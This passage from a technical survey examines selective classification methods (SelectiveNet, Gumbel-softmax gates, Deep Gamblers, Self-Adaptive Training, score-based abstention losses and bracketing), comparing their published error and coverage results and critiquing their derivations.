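Raising λ for lower targets would remove part of this problem. A 10% target would need a λ of 2,048 to keep the largest rise the same as it is for an 80% target, but a penalty that large could make training unstable in other ways.

### Meeting the coverage target

Even at moderate targets, the trained network does not reach the coverage it was trained for. On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured these coverages on test images, with a softmax-response cutoff taken from the training data for comparison:

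| Target | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.3% | 60.2% |
| 75% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| 85% | 85.3% | 72.1% |
| 90% | 87.7% | 76.4% |
| 95% | 91.0% | 82.3% |

SelectiveNet missed the target coverage by 3.6 points on average, and softmax response missed it by 12. If the target is treated as a minimum, SelectiveNet fell short only at the two highest targets. But answering more inputs than required also tends to raise the error rate, because the extra inputs are usually the less certain ones.

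SelectiveNet's actual coverages span about 14 percentage points, while the targets span 25. This may be because training constrains the average gate value, but the deployed model answers whenever the gate is above 0.5. For example, if 77% of images have a gate of 0.9 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.69 and the model answers 77%. If 91% have a gate of 1 and the rest have 0.4, the average is 0.95 and the model answers 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a different but compatible explanation. They attribute the mismatch to the usual difference between training and test data, which the high capacity of neural networks can amplify.

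The remedy is the quantile cutoff described earlier, applied to the gate. The (1 − b) quantile of g on n separate unlabelled inputs, written τ, replaces the cutoff of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent yes/no outcomes can stray from its expected value, gives

Pr(coverage misses b by more than ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The exponent in the paper's bound is missing its minus sign. As printed, the bound is always at least 2, so it rules nothing out, but the margin of error ε that Geifman and El-Yaniv derive from it is correct. With 95% confidence, ε is about 10 percentage points for 200 inputs and about 4 for 1,000.

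Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a cutoff chosen before seeing the sample, but τ depends on the sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality holds for all cutoffs at once and has the same right-hand side, so the result still holds as long as few inputs share the same gate value.

The bound also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the n inputs. Rubi and Katz recalibrated their gates in this way on two image tasks. On folds of about 34,000 face photographs, coverage stayed within one percentage point of every target. On a test set of 200 hand X-rays, coverage was 68% for a target of 90% and zero for a target of 30%. They attribute these errors to the small sample, but a test set of 200 images explains errors of only about ten points. The validation images were probably also too few, or differed from the test images.

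Recalibration works equally well for softmax response or any other score, so once coverage is recalibrated, more accurate coverage is no longer a reason to prefer SelectiveNet. The comparison then depends on each method's errors at equal coverage.

### Errors on three image data sets

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared recalibrated SelectiveNets with a standard VGG-16 that had no selection head. Besides CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN, they used Cats vs. Dogs, a set of 25,000 photographs. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers among the images each model answered:

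| Coverage | CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet | CIFAR-10, softmax response | SVHN, SelectiveNet | SVHN, softmax response | Cats vs. Dogs, SelectiveNet | Cats vs. Dogs, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16 | 4.55 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| 90% | 2.43 | 2.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.43 | 1.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
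| 75% | 0.48 | 0.63 | – | – | – | – |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.42 | – | – | – | – |

SelectiveNet had a lower error than softmax response everywhere except on SVHN at 95% coverage, where the two were level. MC-dropout did about as well as softmax response on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On Cats vs. Dogs at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet halved the error of softmax response, but its lead over MC-dropout, which had an error of 0.55%, was smaller.

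SelectiveNet's relative improvement over softmax response on CIFAR-10 grows from 9% at 95% coverage to 24% at 70%, but the larger figure reflects a difference of only about seven images. On the 10,000-image test set, SelectiveNet made about 22 mistakes at 70% coverage and softmax response made about 29. At 90% coverage, they made about 219 and 260. The improvement is consistent across coverages and data sets, which is better evidence than any single result.

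These results do not show whether the selection head chooses inputs well, because SelectiveNet differs from the baseline in both its predictor and its gate. A better predictor would lower the error even with an ordinary confidence threshold. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) later attributed the advantage of such methods to a classifier that generalises better, not to how they select inputs.

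Geifman and El-Yaniv also looked for specialisation in the features of networks trained for CIFAR-10. They used t-SNE, a method that plots each image's features as a point on a plane, placing similar ones close together where possible. In the standard network, images of different classes formed fairly separate clusters whether or not softmax response rejected them. In a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage, the rejected images of several classes, including airplanes, ships and birds, were mixed together, mostly in a central cluster.

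They suggest that SelectiveNet doesn't waste capacity on separating images it will reject, as the exam story predicts. But the selection head uses the same features and, as they also note, can identify images to reject more easily if those images lie close together. Training the gate could therefore have produced the cluster without helping the predictor.

### One model per budget

The target b is part of the loss, so each new coverage budget requires training a new network. A risk-coverage curve with six points takes six training runs of 300 passes through the data each. Softmax response needs only one run because only the cutoff changes. Rubi and Katz estimate that a ten-point curve for their version takes roughly 16 times as much training as one ordinary model.

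An option that takes less compute is to train one SelectiveNet and recalibrate it to other coverage budgets. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this on CIFAR-10 with five networks. Each row of the table except the last shows one network's error after recalibration to the coverage in each column. The last row repeats the softmax-response results.

| Trained for | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
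| 70% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.47 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| 85% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 2.43 |
| Softmax response | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 2.89 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv conclude that each network is nearly the best at the coverage it was trained for and that the others are often worse there, so training optimises for the specific budget. The table supports this only at the extremes. The network trained for 90% coverage does badly at 70%, and those trained for 70% and 75% do somewhat badly at 90%.

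Between those extremes, the training budget makes little difference. The network trained for 80% coverage is within 0.07 points of the matching network in every column and beats softmax response in all five. The network trained for 90% has lower error at 80% coverage than the one trained for 80%. One network would therefore have been enough for this range of budgets.

This also weakens the exam story as an explanation of the results. If SelectiveNet did better than softmax response because each predictor neglected exactly the inputs outside its budget, changing the budget after training should have removed more of the advantage. Most of the advantage seems to come from something all five networks share.

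### Predicting the strength of concrete

SelectiveNet also works for regression, where a network outputs a number and softmax response is unavailable. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on 1,030 samples of concrete, predicting compressive strength from age and seven ingredients. The body was a single layer of 64 units. As a baseline, they ran a network 200 times on each input with MC-dropout and rejected the inputs whose predictions varied most.

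| Coverage | SelectiveNet, mean squared error | MC-dropout, mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.45 | 39.01 | 1% |
| 90% | 35.35 | 36.97 | 4% |
| 80% | 30.48 | 35.53 | 14% |
| 70% | 27.94 | 33.70 | 17% |
| 60% | 27.12 | 31.23 | 13% |
| 50% | 26.81 | 28.90 | 7% |

Below 90% coverage, SelectiveNet reduces squared error by between 7% and 17%. The paper's text lists this reduction as 26.81% to 30.48%, but those figures are SelectiveNet's squared errors at 50% and 80% coverage, copied in place of the percentages.

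Better training settings made a larger difference than the choice of method. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (Salem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) retrained SelectiveNet on the same data but lowered the learning rate in stages, where the original experiment had kept it constant. The error at 50% coverage was 14.43, compared with 26.81 originally. The two experiments split the data differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the 2019 networks were poorly trained.

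### Training with yes-or-no gates

A deployed SelectiveNet either makes a prediction for each input or abstains, but during training the gate only gives each input a weight. Salem and colleagues wanted to remove this mismatch. A yes-or-no gate has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train it directly. They therefore used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which makes a random choice in a way that still provides a gradient.

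The selection head's output g is now the probability of answering. For each training input, the method has three steps:

1. It draws two random numbers, G₁ and G₂, from the Gumbel distribution. One can produce such a number as −log(−log u), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. It answers if log g + G₁ is greater than log(1 − g) + G₂, and abstains otherwise. The Gumbel distribution has the special property that this happens with probability exactly g.
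3. To compute the gradient, it replaces the yes-or-no result with the smooth function

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−[log(g/(1 − g)) + G₁ − G₂] / τ))

Here τ is a temperature, unrelated to the recalibration cutoff. At a high temperature, s is close to one half whatever the gate value. As τ approaches zero, s approaches the yes-or-no result. The loss always uses gates of exactly 0 or 1, and only the gradient uses s, so the gradient is approximate. Training starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

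In the experiments, the temperature stayed well above zero. For the concrete data, it started at 30 and fell by 1.5% every five passes, reaching about 2.7 after all 800 passes. At that temperature, with g = 0.7 and no noise, s is 0.58, still far from 1.

With the yes-or-no gates, the total loss and the coverage are the same on average as in SelectiveNet. An input with g = 0.3 gets full weight in 30% of random draws, while SelectiveNet would give it a weight of 0.3 every time. The objective still multiplies the gate by the loss, so the problem remains non-convex.

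A more important difference may be the gate's slope when it is almost closed. At a raw score z of −8, the sigmoid gate has a value of about 0.0003 and a slope of about the same size. At the same z, with a temperature of 2.7 and no noise, the slope of s is about 0.017, some 50 times larger. Gates that have almost closed can therefore reopen more easily, which should reduce early lock-in. Salem and colleagues did not test this explanation.

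They compared the two methods on the concrete data and on house prices in California and Ames, Iowa, with the same training budget and five runs each. They ranked the test inputs by g and answered exactly the required share, so the results depend only on the ranking and the predictor. The concrete columns give mean squared error, and the others give the average error in thousands of dollars.

| Coverage | Concrete, Gumbel-softmax | Concrete, SelectiveNet | California, Gumbel-softmax | California, SelectiveNet | Ames, Gumbel-softmax | Ames, SelectiveNet |
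|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.84 | 32.82 | 45.1 | 45.5 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 25.13 | 26.56 | 41.9 | 43.6 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 21.15 | 21.80 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 70% | 16.17 | 18.59 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| 60% | 13.72 | 17.59 | 33.8 | 39.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 11.15 | 14.43 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 9.5 | 10.1 |

The Gumbel-softmax network had the lower error whenever it could abstain. The California result is the most convincing, with a difference of $5,600 at 50% coverage and a spread of about $1,500 for each method. On the concrete data, the difference at that coverage is 3.3, with spreads of 2.1 and 2.6. On Ames, the differences are small throughout.

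On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.8% at 90% coverage and from 92.6% to 93.3% at 80% coverage. At 60% and 50% coverage, the two methods were equally accurate. Salem and colleagues did not include a softmax-response threshold in this comparison, so it shows an improvement over SelectiveNet but does not test for one over ordinary training.

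## Treating abstention as an extra class

SelectiveNet needs a selection head, an auxiliary head and a new training run for each coverage budget. A simpler design adds an abstain output to an ordinary K-class classifier. A single softmax covers all K + 1 outputs, so raising the probability of abstaining lowers the total probability of the K classes. The gate uses the abstain output as a score and rejects the inputs where it is highest.

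No training input has the label "abstain", so under cross-entropy, −log p_y, the best value for the extra output would always be zero. The loss has to reward abstaining in some other way.

### Betting with a reserve

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, take the reward from a horse race. A gambler bets on K horses and keeps some money in reserve. Each dollar on the winner becomes o dollars, each dollar on another horse is lost, and the reserve keeps its value. If the gambler bets a share p_k on each horse k and horse y wins, the race multiplies the gambler's wealth by o·p_y + p_abstain. These factors multiply from race to race, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. Dividing by o changes this only by a constant, which leads to the loss

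−log(p_y + p_abstain / o)

With o = 2, abstaining completely gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whatever the label is. Assigning a probability of 0.1 to the right class and none to abstention gives a loss of 2.30.

The payoff o must be between 1 and K. If o is below 1, even a winning bet loses money. If o is above K, betting equally on every horse guarantees a profit, so there is no reason to keep a reserve.

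To find the ideal reserve, suppose the gambler starts with everything in reserve and moves a tiny amount δ to a horse whose chance of winning is q. The expected gain is (o·q − 1)·δ, which is positive only if q exceeds 1/o. The ideal model therefore abstains completely when no class has a probability above 1/o, which is Chow's rule with c = 1 − 1/o. For o = 2, the threshold is 0.5.

If the top class has a probability p above 1/o and the model bets on that class alone, the best reserve is

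p_abstain = o·(1 − p) / (o − 1)

With o = 2, the reserve is 0.5 when the top probability is 0.75 and 0.2 when it is 0.9. Rejecting every input with a reserve above 0.2 is then the same as rejecting those with a top probability below 0.9, so a cutoff on the reserve can reproduce Chow's rule at stricter levels too.

*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) gives this formula for any payoff between 1 and K, but betting on one class alone is always best only when o is at most 2. With a higher payoff, a gambler can profit by backing two horses. The table shows the ideal reserve for ten classes when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes:

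| Most probable classes | Reserve at o = 2 | Reserve at o = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 and 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.075 |

At o = 6, the best answer for the input in the last row is wrong half the time, yet that input has a lower abstain score than the one in the first row. A gate that ranks inputs by this score would answer the last-row input before the first-row one. Liu and colleagues searched payoffs from 2 to 9.8 on CIFAR-10, and in almost all of that range the ideal score can differ from Chow's rule.

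### Collapse during training

Training can still get stuck with the gambler's loss, even though it doesn't multiply a gate by a loss. With ten classes, an untrained network gives each one a probability of about 0.1. Abstaining is the better choice until the network can raise some class's probability above 1/o, which takes longer when o is low.

Once the network abstains on almost everything, its predictor learns very slowly, as it would behind a closed gate. Suppose the abstain output is 0.98, each class has probability 0.002, and o = 2. The gradient on the correct class's raw score then has a magnitude of about 0.002, compared with 0.998 under cross-entropy at the same class probability.

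Liu and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 networks learned to abstain on every input when o was below 6.3. They avoided this by training with cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data and then switching to the gambler's loss, a schedule similar to Slow-Start.

Learning less from uncertain inputs can also improve accuracy when training labels are noisy. In one experiment, *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* corrupted labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a rate of 80%. A network trained with cross-entropy memorised every training label and got 19% of test images right. With the gambler's loss, the network fitted only about 30% of the training labels and got 76% of test images right.

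### Self-Adaptive Training

The gambler's loss doesn't indicate which inputs deserve a high abstain score. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, use the network's own past predictions for this. Each training input has a target t, which starts at 1. After each pass through the data, the method moves t slightly towards the probability that the network currently gives to the labelled class:

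t ← 0.99·t + 0.01·p_y

The loss on that input is

−t·log p_y − (1 − t)·log p_abstain

For a fixed t, this loss is lowest when p_y = t and p_abstain = 1 − t. If the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of only 0.2, t falls to about 0.49 after 100 passes and 0.24 after 300, so abstaining reduces the loss more and more. If the network memorises an input immediately, t stays near 1 for that input, even if its label is wrong.

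Huang and colleagues developed the running average to correct wrong labels. With 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels corrupted, the averaged predictions gave the right class for 94.6% of training images.

Unlike the gambler's loss, this method has no fixed ideal score. Suppose that the network can't tell certain images apart and that a share q of them has a particular label. The best output for that class is then q times the target t, which is below t unless q is 1, so the target keeps falling. After 300 passes, the abstain score would be about 0.33 if the most common label has a share of 0.9, and about 0.86 if it has a share of 0.5, assuming the other labels split the rest evenly. The more ambiguous images sensibly get the higher score, but with enough training both scores would approach 1. The meaning of a score therefore depends on how long training lasts.

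### What is proved for score-based losses

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, study the extra class with a rejection cost c. The model chooses whichever of its K + 1 outputs has the highest score. Since abstaining also counts as failing to output the right class, the true loss equals

1[output ≠ y] + (1 − c) · 1[output ≠ abstain] − (1 − c)

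This gives 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for abstaining. The product of gate and loss has disappeared without any approximation. Replacing each indicator with cross-entropy and dropping the constant gives a loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020:

−log p_y − (1 − c)·log p_abstain

Unlike the gambler's loss, this loss is convex for a model whose raw scores are linear in its weights. Its ideal class outputs are the true class probabilities divided by 2 − c, and its ideal abstain output is (1 − c)/(2 − c), so comparing the largest class output with the abstain output reproduces Chow's rule. Because the ideal abstain output is the same for every input (about 0.47 at c = 0.1), the gate has to rank inputs by the gap between these two outputs to meet a coverage budget.

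Mao and colleagues prove bounds for function classes, such as linear models and neural networks, in which every label has the same set of scoring functions and scores can take any value. If the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum and the minimizability gaps are zero, the true loss is within √(2(2 − c)ε) of its minimum for cross-entropy and within (K + 1)ε for mean absolute error. With ten classes and c = 0.05, guaranteeing a true loss within 0.01 of its minimum requires an ε of about 0.000026 for cross-entropy or 0.0009 for mean absolute error. The corresponding bound for a separate gate with mean absolute error requires 0.00000025.

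*Who Should Predict?* showed that the cross-entropy version lacks realizable consistency, so it can miss a perfect solution that the model could represent. Mao and colleagues prove that a two-stage version, which trains the classifier first and then the abstain score, has both realizable consistency and consistency over all functions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) studies the same two properties for deferral to a fallback.

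The two-stage version also did better in their experiments. The table gives the average loss, including the rejection cost:

| Data set | Rejection cost | One stage, cross-entropy | One stage, generalised cross-entropy | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.03 | 1.61% | 2.16% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 4.48% | 3.62% | 3.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 10.40% | 14.99% | 9.54% |

Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Networks trained with it had a loss of 14.99% on CIFAR-100, almost exactly the 15% that a model would get by rejecting every image, so they had probably collapsed. Mao and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to a bound that worsens with the number of classes.

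With two-stage training, the results for an extra class are within about 0.3 points of those for a separate gate. The order of training seems to matter more than whether the abstain score is an extra class or a separate function.

### Choosing the cutoff and the payoff

None of these losses contains a coverage term, so a quantile cutoff has to enforce the budget after training. One network can therefore work for every budget, which Liu and colleagues present as an advantage over SelectiveNet.

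*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a rule for Deep Gamblers that needs no cutoff: the model answers whenever o times the top class output exceeds the abstain output. With o = 2 and the remaining probability spread thinly over the other classes, an ideal model answers when the top probability is above two thirds. The rule doesn't control coverage, which could take any value.

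The payoff also has to be tuned. Liu and colleagues found that lower payoffs taught the network to reject better but made the results more variable, while high payoffs made the abstain scores so small that numerical error affected them. Their CIFAR-10 search took 40 training runs, one per payoff, whereas SelectiveNet's six-point curve took six.

### The published comparisons

An extended version of Huang and colleagues' work, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), compares the methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers among the images each method answered:

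| Coverage | CIFAR-10, Self-Adaptive Training | CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers | CIFAR-10, softmax response | SVHN, Self-Adaptive Training | SVHN, Deep Gamblers | SVHN, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05 | 6.12 | 6.79 | 2.75 | 3.24 | 3.21 |
| 95% | 3.37 | 3.49 | 4.55 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.89 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 85% | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
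| 80% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.42 | – | – | – |

Both extra-class methods had lower error than SelectiveNet at 80% coverage and above, except on SVHN at full coverage, where Deep Gamblers had slightly higher error. At 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had the lowest error, 0.32%. The extra-class methods made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 at full coverage, so part of their lead came from better classification. The softmax-response figures came from the 2019 SelectiveNet experiments, and neither group reran that baseline.

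The best Deep Gamblers model on Cats vs. Dogs is further evidence that the abstain score was not the main source of the gains. It used a payoff of 2 with two classes, where any reserve from zero to 2(1 − p) gives the same ideal loss, so the loss doesn't determine the score. Even so, its error at 90% coverage was 0.59%, compared with 1.10% for softmax response. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to better internal features. On MNIST, they found that applying softmax response to their network rejected almost the same images as the abstain score did.

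### Improving the features instead

In *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) drop the abstain output and work on the features directly. They prove a generalisation bound that combines the Max Hinge loss on the training data with a term that grows when images of the same class have widely scattered features. Their method therefore tries to bring those features closer together.

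For an image labelled "cat", the method collects other images that the network correctly classifies as cats and images that it wrongly classifies as cats. An additional loss pulls the image's features towards the first group and away from the second. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 to a correct example and 0.5 to a single wrong one, this loss is about 0.02. If the similarities are swapped, it is about 4. The method multiplies the loss by the image's softmax response, so confident predictions with features close to the second group change the most. After training, softmax response serves as the gate.

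Wu and colleagues also trained the older methods again under the same conditions, with five runs each. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, which the networks had to classify as "attractive" or not. The table gives error percentages, with Self-Adaptive Training and Deep Gamblers using their own abstain scores:

| Data set and coverage | Contrastive method | Self-Adaptive Training | Deep Gamblers | Ordinary training with softmax response |
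|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 2.01 | 2.35 | 2.26 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 16.07 | 16.84 | 17.20 | 17.09 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 3.95 | 4.32 | 5.48 | 4.36 |
| CelebA, 80% | 12.51 | 13.38 | 14.36 | 13.37 |
| CelebA, 50% | 4.93 | 5.68 | 6.27 | 5.92 |

The extra-class methods no longer lead on CIFAR-10. At 90% coverage, Deep Gamblers' error is close to its original 2.19%, but the error of ordinary training with softmax response has fallen from 2.89% to 2.19%, so much of the original lead seems to have come from a weak baseline. Both extra-class methods also usually improve when softmax response replaces their abstain score.

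The contrastive method's advantage is clearer on the harder data sets, but much of it also comes from better classification. On ImageNet at 50% coverage, its error was 4.79%, compared with 5.57% for an improved version of Self-Adaptive Training that used softmax response. The difference shrank from 0.78 to 0.24 percentage points when Wu and colleagues used a contrastive network from a shorter training run, so that both methods were about equally accurate at full coverage.

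In *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) return to SelectiveNet's separate gate and add a penalty for the squared difference between the gate value and the softmax response. They add it because a network can fit its training images almost perfectly, and the gate then can't learn from the training losses which images are difficult. They report lower selective risk than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs.

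The extra class has a counterpart in language models, which choose each word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. *I Don't Know* (2024) adds a vocabulary entry that means "I don't know" and trains the model to shift probability to it when the model would otherwise predict the wrong word. This needs no uncertainty labels, because the ordinary training text shows where the model's predictions are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training language models to abstain comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

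## Splitting the problem into one-sided problems

The methods so far all train something to decide when to abstain, such as a gate, a selection head or an extra output. In *Budget Learning via Bracketing*, Gangrade and colleagues instead train two predictors, and the model abstains where they disagree. One predictor may only err by answering 0 when the truth is 1, and the other may only err in the opposite direction. Each can therefore be trained alone, with no gate multiplying its loss.

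### Two predictors around a fallback

The setting is a small device that can send difficult inputs to a fallback model f₀ in the cloud. The fallback answers 0 or 1, and its answers count as the truth. The device runs two simple functions, h⁻ and h⁺, with

h⁻(x) ≤ f₀(x) ≤ h⁺(x) for every input x

Such a pair is called a bracket. When both functions give the same output, f₀ must have that value too, so the device can answer without error. They can disagree only when h⁻ is 0 and h⁺ is 1. f₀ could then be either value, so the device sends the input to the cloud.

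Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the fallback f₀ answers 1 from 2 to 5 and from 6 to 10, and 0 elsewhere. The device can only compare x with a single cutoff. The best function below f₀ outputs 1 above 6, and the best function above f₀ outputs 1 above 2. They agree below 2 and above 6, so the device answers 60% of inputs and sends the other 40% to the fallback. The lower function is wrong from 2 to 5, on 30% of inputs, and the upper one is wrong from 5 to 6, on 10%, so their errors add up to the 40% that the device sends.

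This holds for every bracket. To prove it, split the disagreements by the fallback's answer:

P(h⁻ ≠ h⁺) = P(h⁻ ≠ h⁺, f₀ = 1) + P(h⁻ ≠ h⁺, f₀ = 0)

When f₀ = 1, h⁺ must be 1, so the two disagree exactly when h⁻ is wrong. When f₀ = 0, h⁻ must be 0, so they disagree exactly when h⁺ is wrong. Neither function can make any other kind of error, so

P(h⁻ ≠ h⁺) = P(h⁻ ≠ f₀) + P(h⁺ ≠ f₀)

The first term depends only on h⁻ and the second only on h⁺. The constraints h⁻ ≤ f₀ and f₀ ≤ h⁺ also each involve only one of the two. Finding the best h⁻ and the best h⁺ separately therefore gives the bracket with the fewest abstentions.

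### Converting a gate into a bracket

Any predictor f and gate g that make no errors on the inputs they answer can be turned into a bracket:

h⁻ = g·f and h⁺ = g·f + 1 − g

Where g = 1, h⁻ and h⁺ both equal f. Where g = 0, h⁻ is 0 and h⁺ is 1, so the bracket (h⁻, h⁺) abstains on the same inputs as the original pair (f, g). It also makes the same errors. A bracket can be converted back to a predictor and a gate by setting the gate to 1 wherever h⁻ and h⁺ agree and using either function as the predictor.

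Gangrade and colleagues conclude that the two formulations are equivalent, but the equivalence holds only if the class of functions contains g·f for every available gate g and predictor f. Suppose the device in the example has a gate that can reject one interval. With a predictor that outputs 1 above 2, the device can reject just the inputs from 5 to 6 and answer the other 90%, compared with 60% for the bracket. A function with one cutoff can't represent the converted h⁻, which would have to output 1 from 2 to 5 and again from 6 to 10.

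Adding all such products to the class closes the gap. The larger class is no more complex than the gates and predictors together, because one gate and one predictor describe each product. But fitting h⁻ then means searching for a gate and a predictor whose product stays below f₀, so each one-sided problem again contains the troublesome product. Gangrade and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by using an ordinary small model for each side.

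The class must also meet two easier conditions. It must contain the constants 0 and 1, which guarantees at least one bracket, the one that sends everything to the cloud. It must also contain 1 − h whenever it contains h, so that a method that approximates from below can also find h⁺ by working on 1 − f₀.

### How much a simple bracket can answer

Polygons illustrate how coverage depends on the device's limits. Suppose the fallback answers 1 inside a convex polygon with D corners, and the device can use only convex polygons with d corners. Gangrade and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of inputs, some bracket answers at least a share 1/⌈D/(d − 2)⌉ of them (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). With 20 corners for the fallback and six for the device, the guaranteed share is one fifth. For h⁻, they cut the large polygon into five pieces with at most six corners each and keep the piece that contains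 the most inputs. For h⁺, they extend the polygon's sides until enough corners disappear.

They also prove a limit in the other direction. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If the fallback's class has VC dimension D and the device's has d, some distribution of inputs and some fallback in the class keep coverage at or below

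√(3 · (d/D) · ln(eD/d))

With d = 10 and D = 10,000, this is about 15%. Gangrade and colleagues consider the bound loose, and real data are rarely the worst case.

### Training one side

A finite sample can't confirm that h⁻ stays below f₀ everywhere, so in practice each side is allowed a little leakage. For h⁻, leakage is the share of inputs on which h⁻ outputs 1 and the fallback outputs 0. If the device should agree with the fallback on a share 1 − ζ of inputs, each side is allowed leakage of ζ/2.

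The model for h⁻ outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises

Σ −log h⁻(x) over inputs with f₀ = 1, plus ξ · Σ −log(1 − h⁻(x)) over inputs with f₀ = 0

This loss is cross-entropy with a weight ξ on the inputs that could leak. With ξ = 0 the model learns to output 1 everywhere, and with a very large ξ it learns to output 0 everywhere. If the model can't tell a group of inputs apart, and the fallback answers 1 on a share p of them, the model's best output for the group is p/(p + ξ(1 − p)). This exceeds one half when p > ξ/(1 + ξ), so with ξ = 9, h⁻ answers 1 only where p is above 0.9.

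The weight doesn't help a model flexible enough to learn p exactly, because raising an ordinary classifier's cutoff to 0.9 gives the same function. It can help a model too simple to get p right everywhere, because errors in p matter only if they move it across 0.9.

Gangrade and colleagues train a model for each of many values of ξ and compare the models on validation data, because no formula gives the value that produces the permitted leakage. They pick the model with the lowest total error among those whose validation leakage is below ζ/2 minus a safety margin. The margin allows for sampling error and grows with the number of values tried. With probability at least 1 − δ, the finished bracket agrees with the fallback on at least 1 − ζ of new inputs.

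The experiments use a looser rule without the margin. Any h⁻ can pair with any h⁺, and the chosen pair sends the fewest validation inputs to the cloud while meeting the target agreement. With 21 values of ξ there are 441 pairs, and with 36 there are 1,296, not counting the different output cutoffs for each.

### Results with digits and photographs

Gangrade and colleagues tested bracketing on three tasks. The first was a synthetic problem with points in a plane, chosen because the results are easy to draw. In the second, the device had to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST with linear functions, which alone agree with the cloud network 90% of the time. In the third, it had to tell apart two random CIFAR-10 classes with networks of about 1,600 parameters, against 460,000 in the cloud. The table gives the share of images that each method sent to the cloud in the second and third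 tasks, averaged over ten pairs of classes for CIFAR-10:

| Task | Target agreement | Bracketing | Confidence threshold | SelectiveNet | Max Hinge | Alternating minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 45.7% | 65.3% | 65.8% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| MNIST | 99% | 38.7% | 51.5% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| MNIST | 98% | 29.9% | 35.8% | 42.3% | 65.1% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 62.0% | 85.4% |
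| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 29.4% | 39.9% | 34.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 21.4% | 27.6% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 61.1% |

Bracketing sent between 20% and 40% of inputs in most rows, and the best competitor sent about 1.2 to 1.4 times as many. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average over ten pairs of classes, and at the 99% target the share ranged from 6% of images for the easiest pair to 62% for the hardest. Bracketing sent fewer images than SelectiveNet on nine of the ten pairs.

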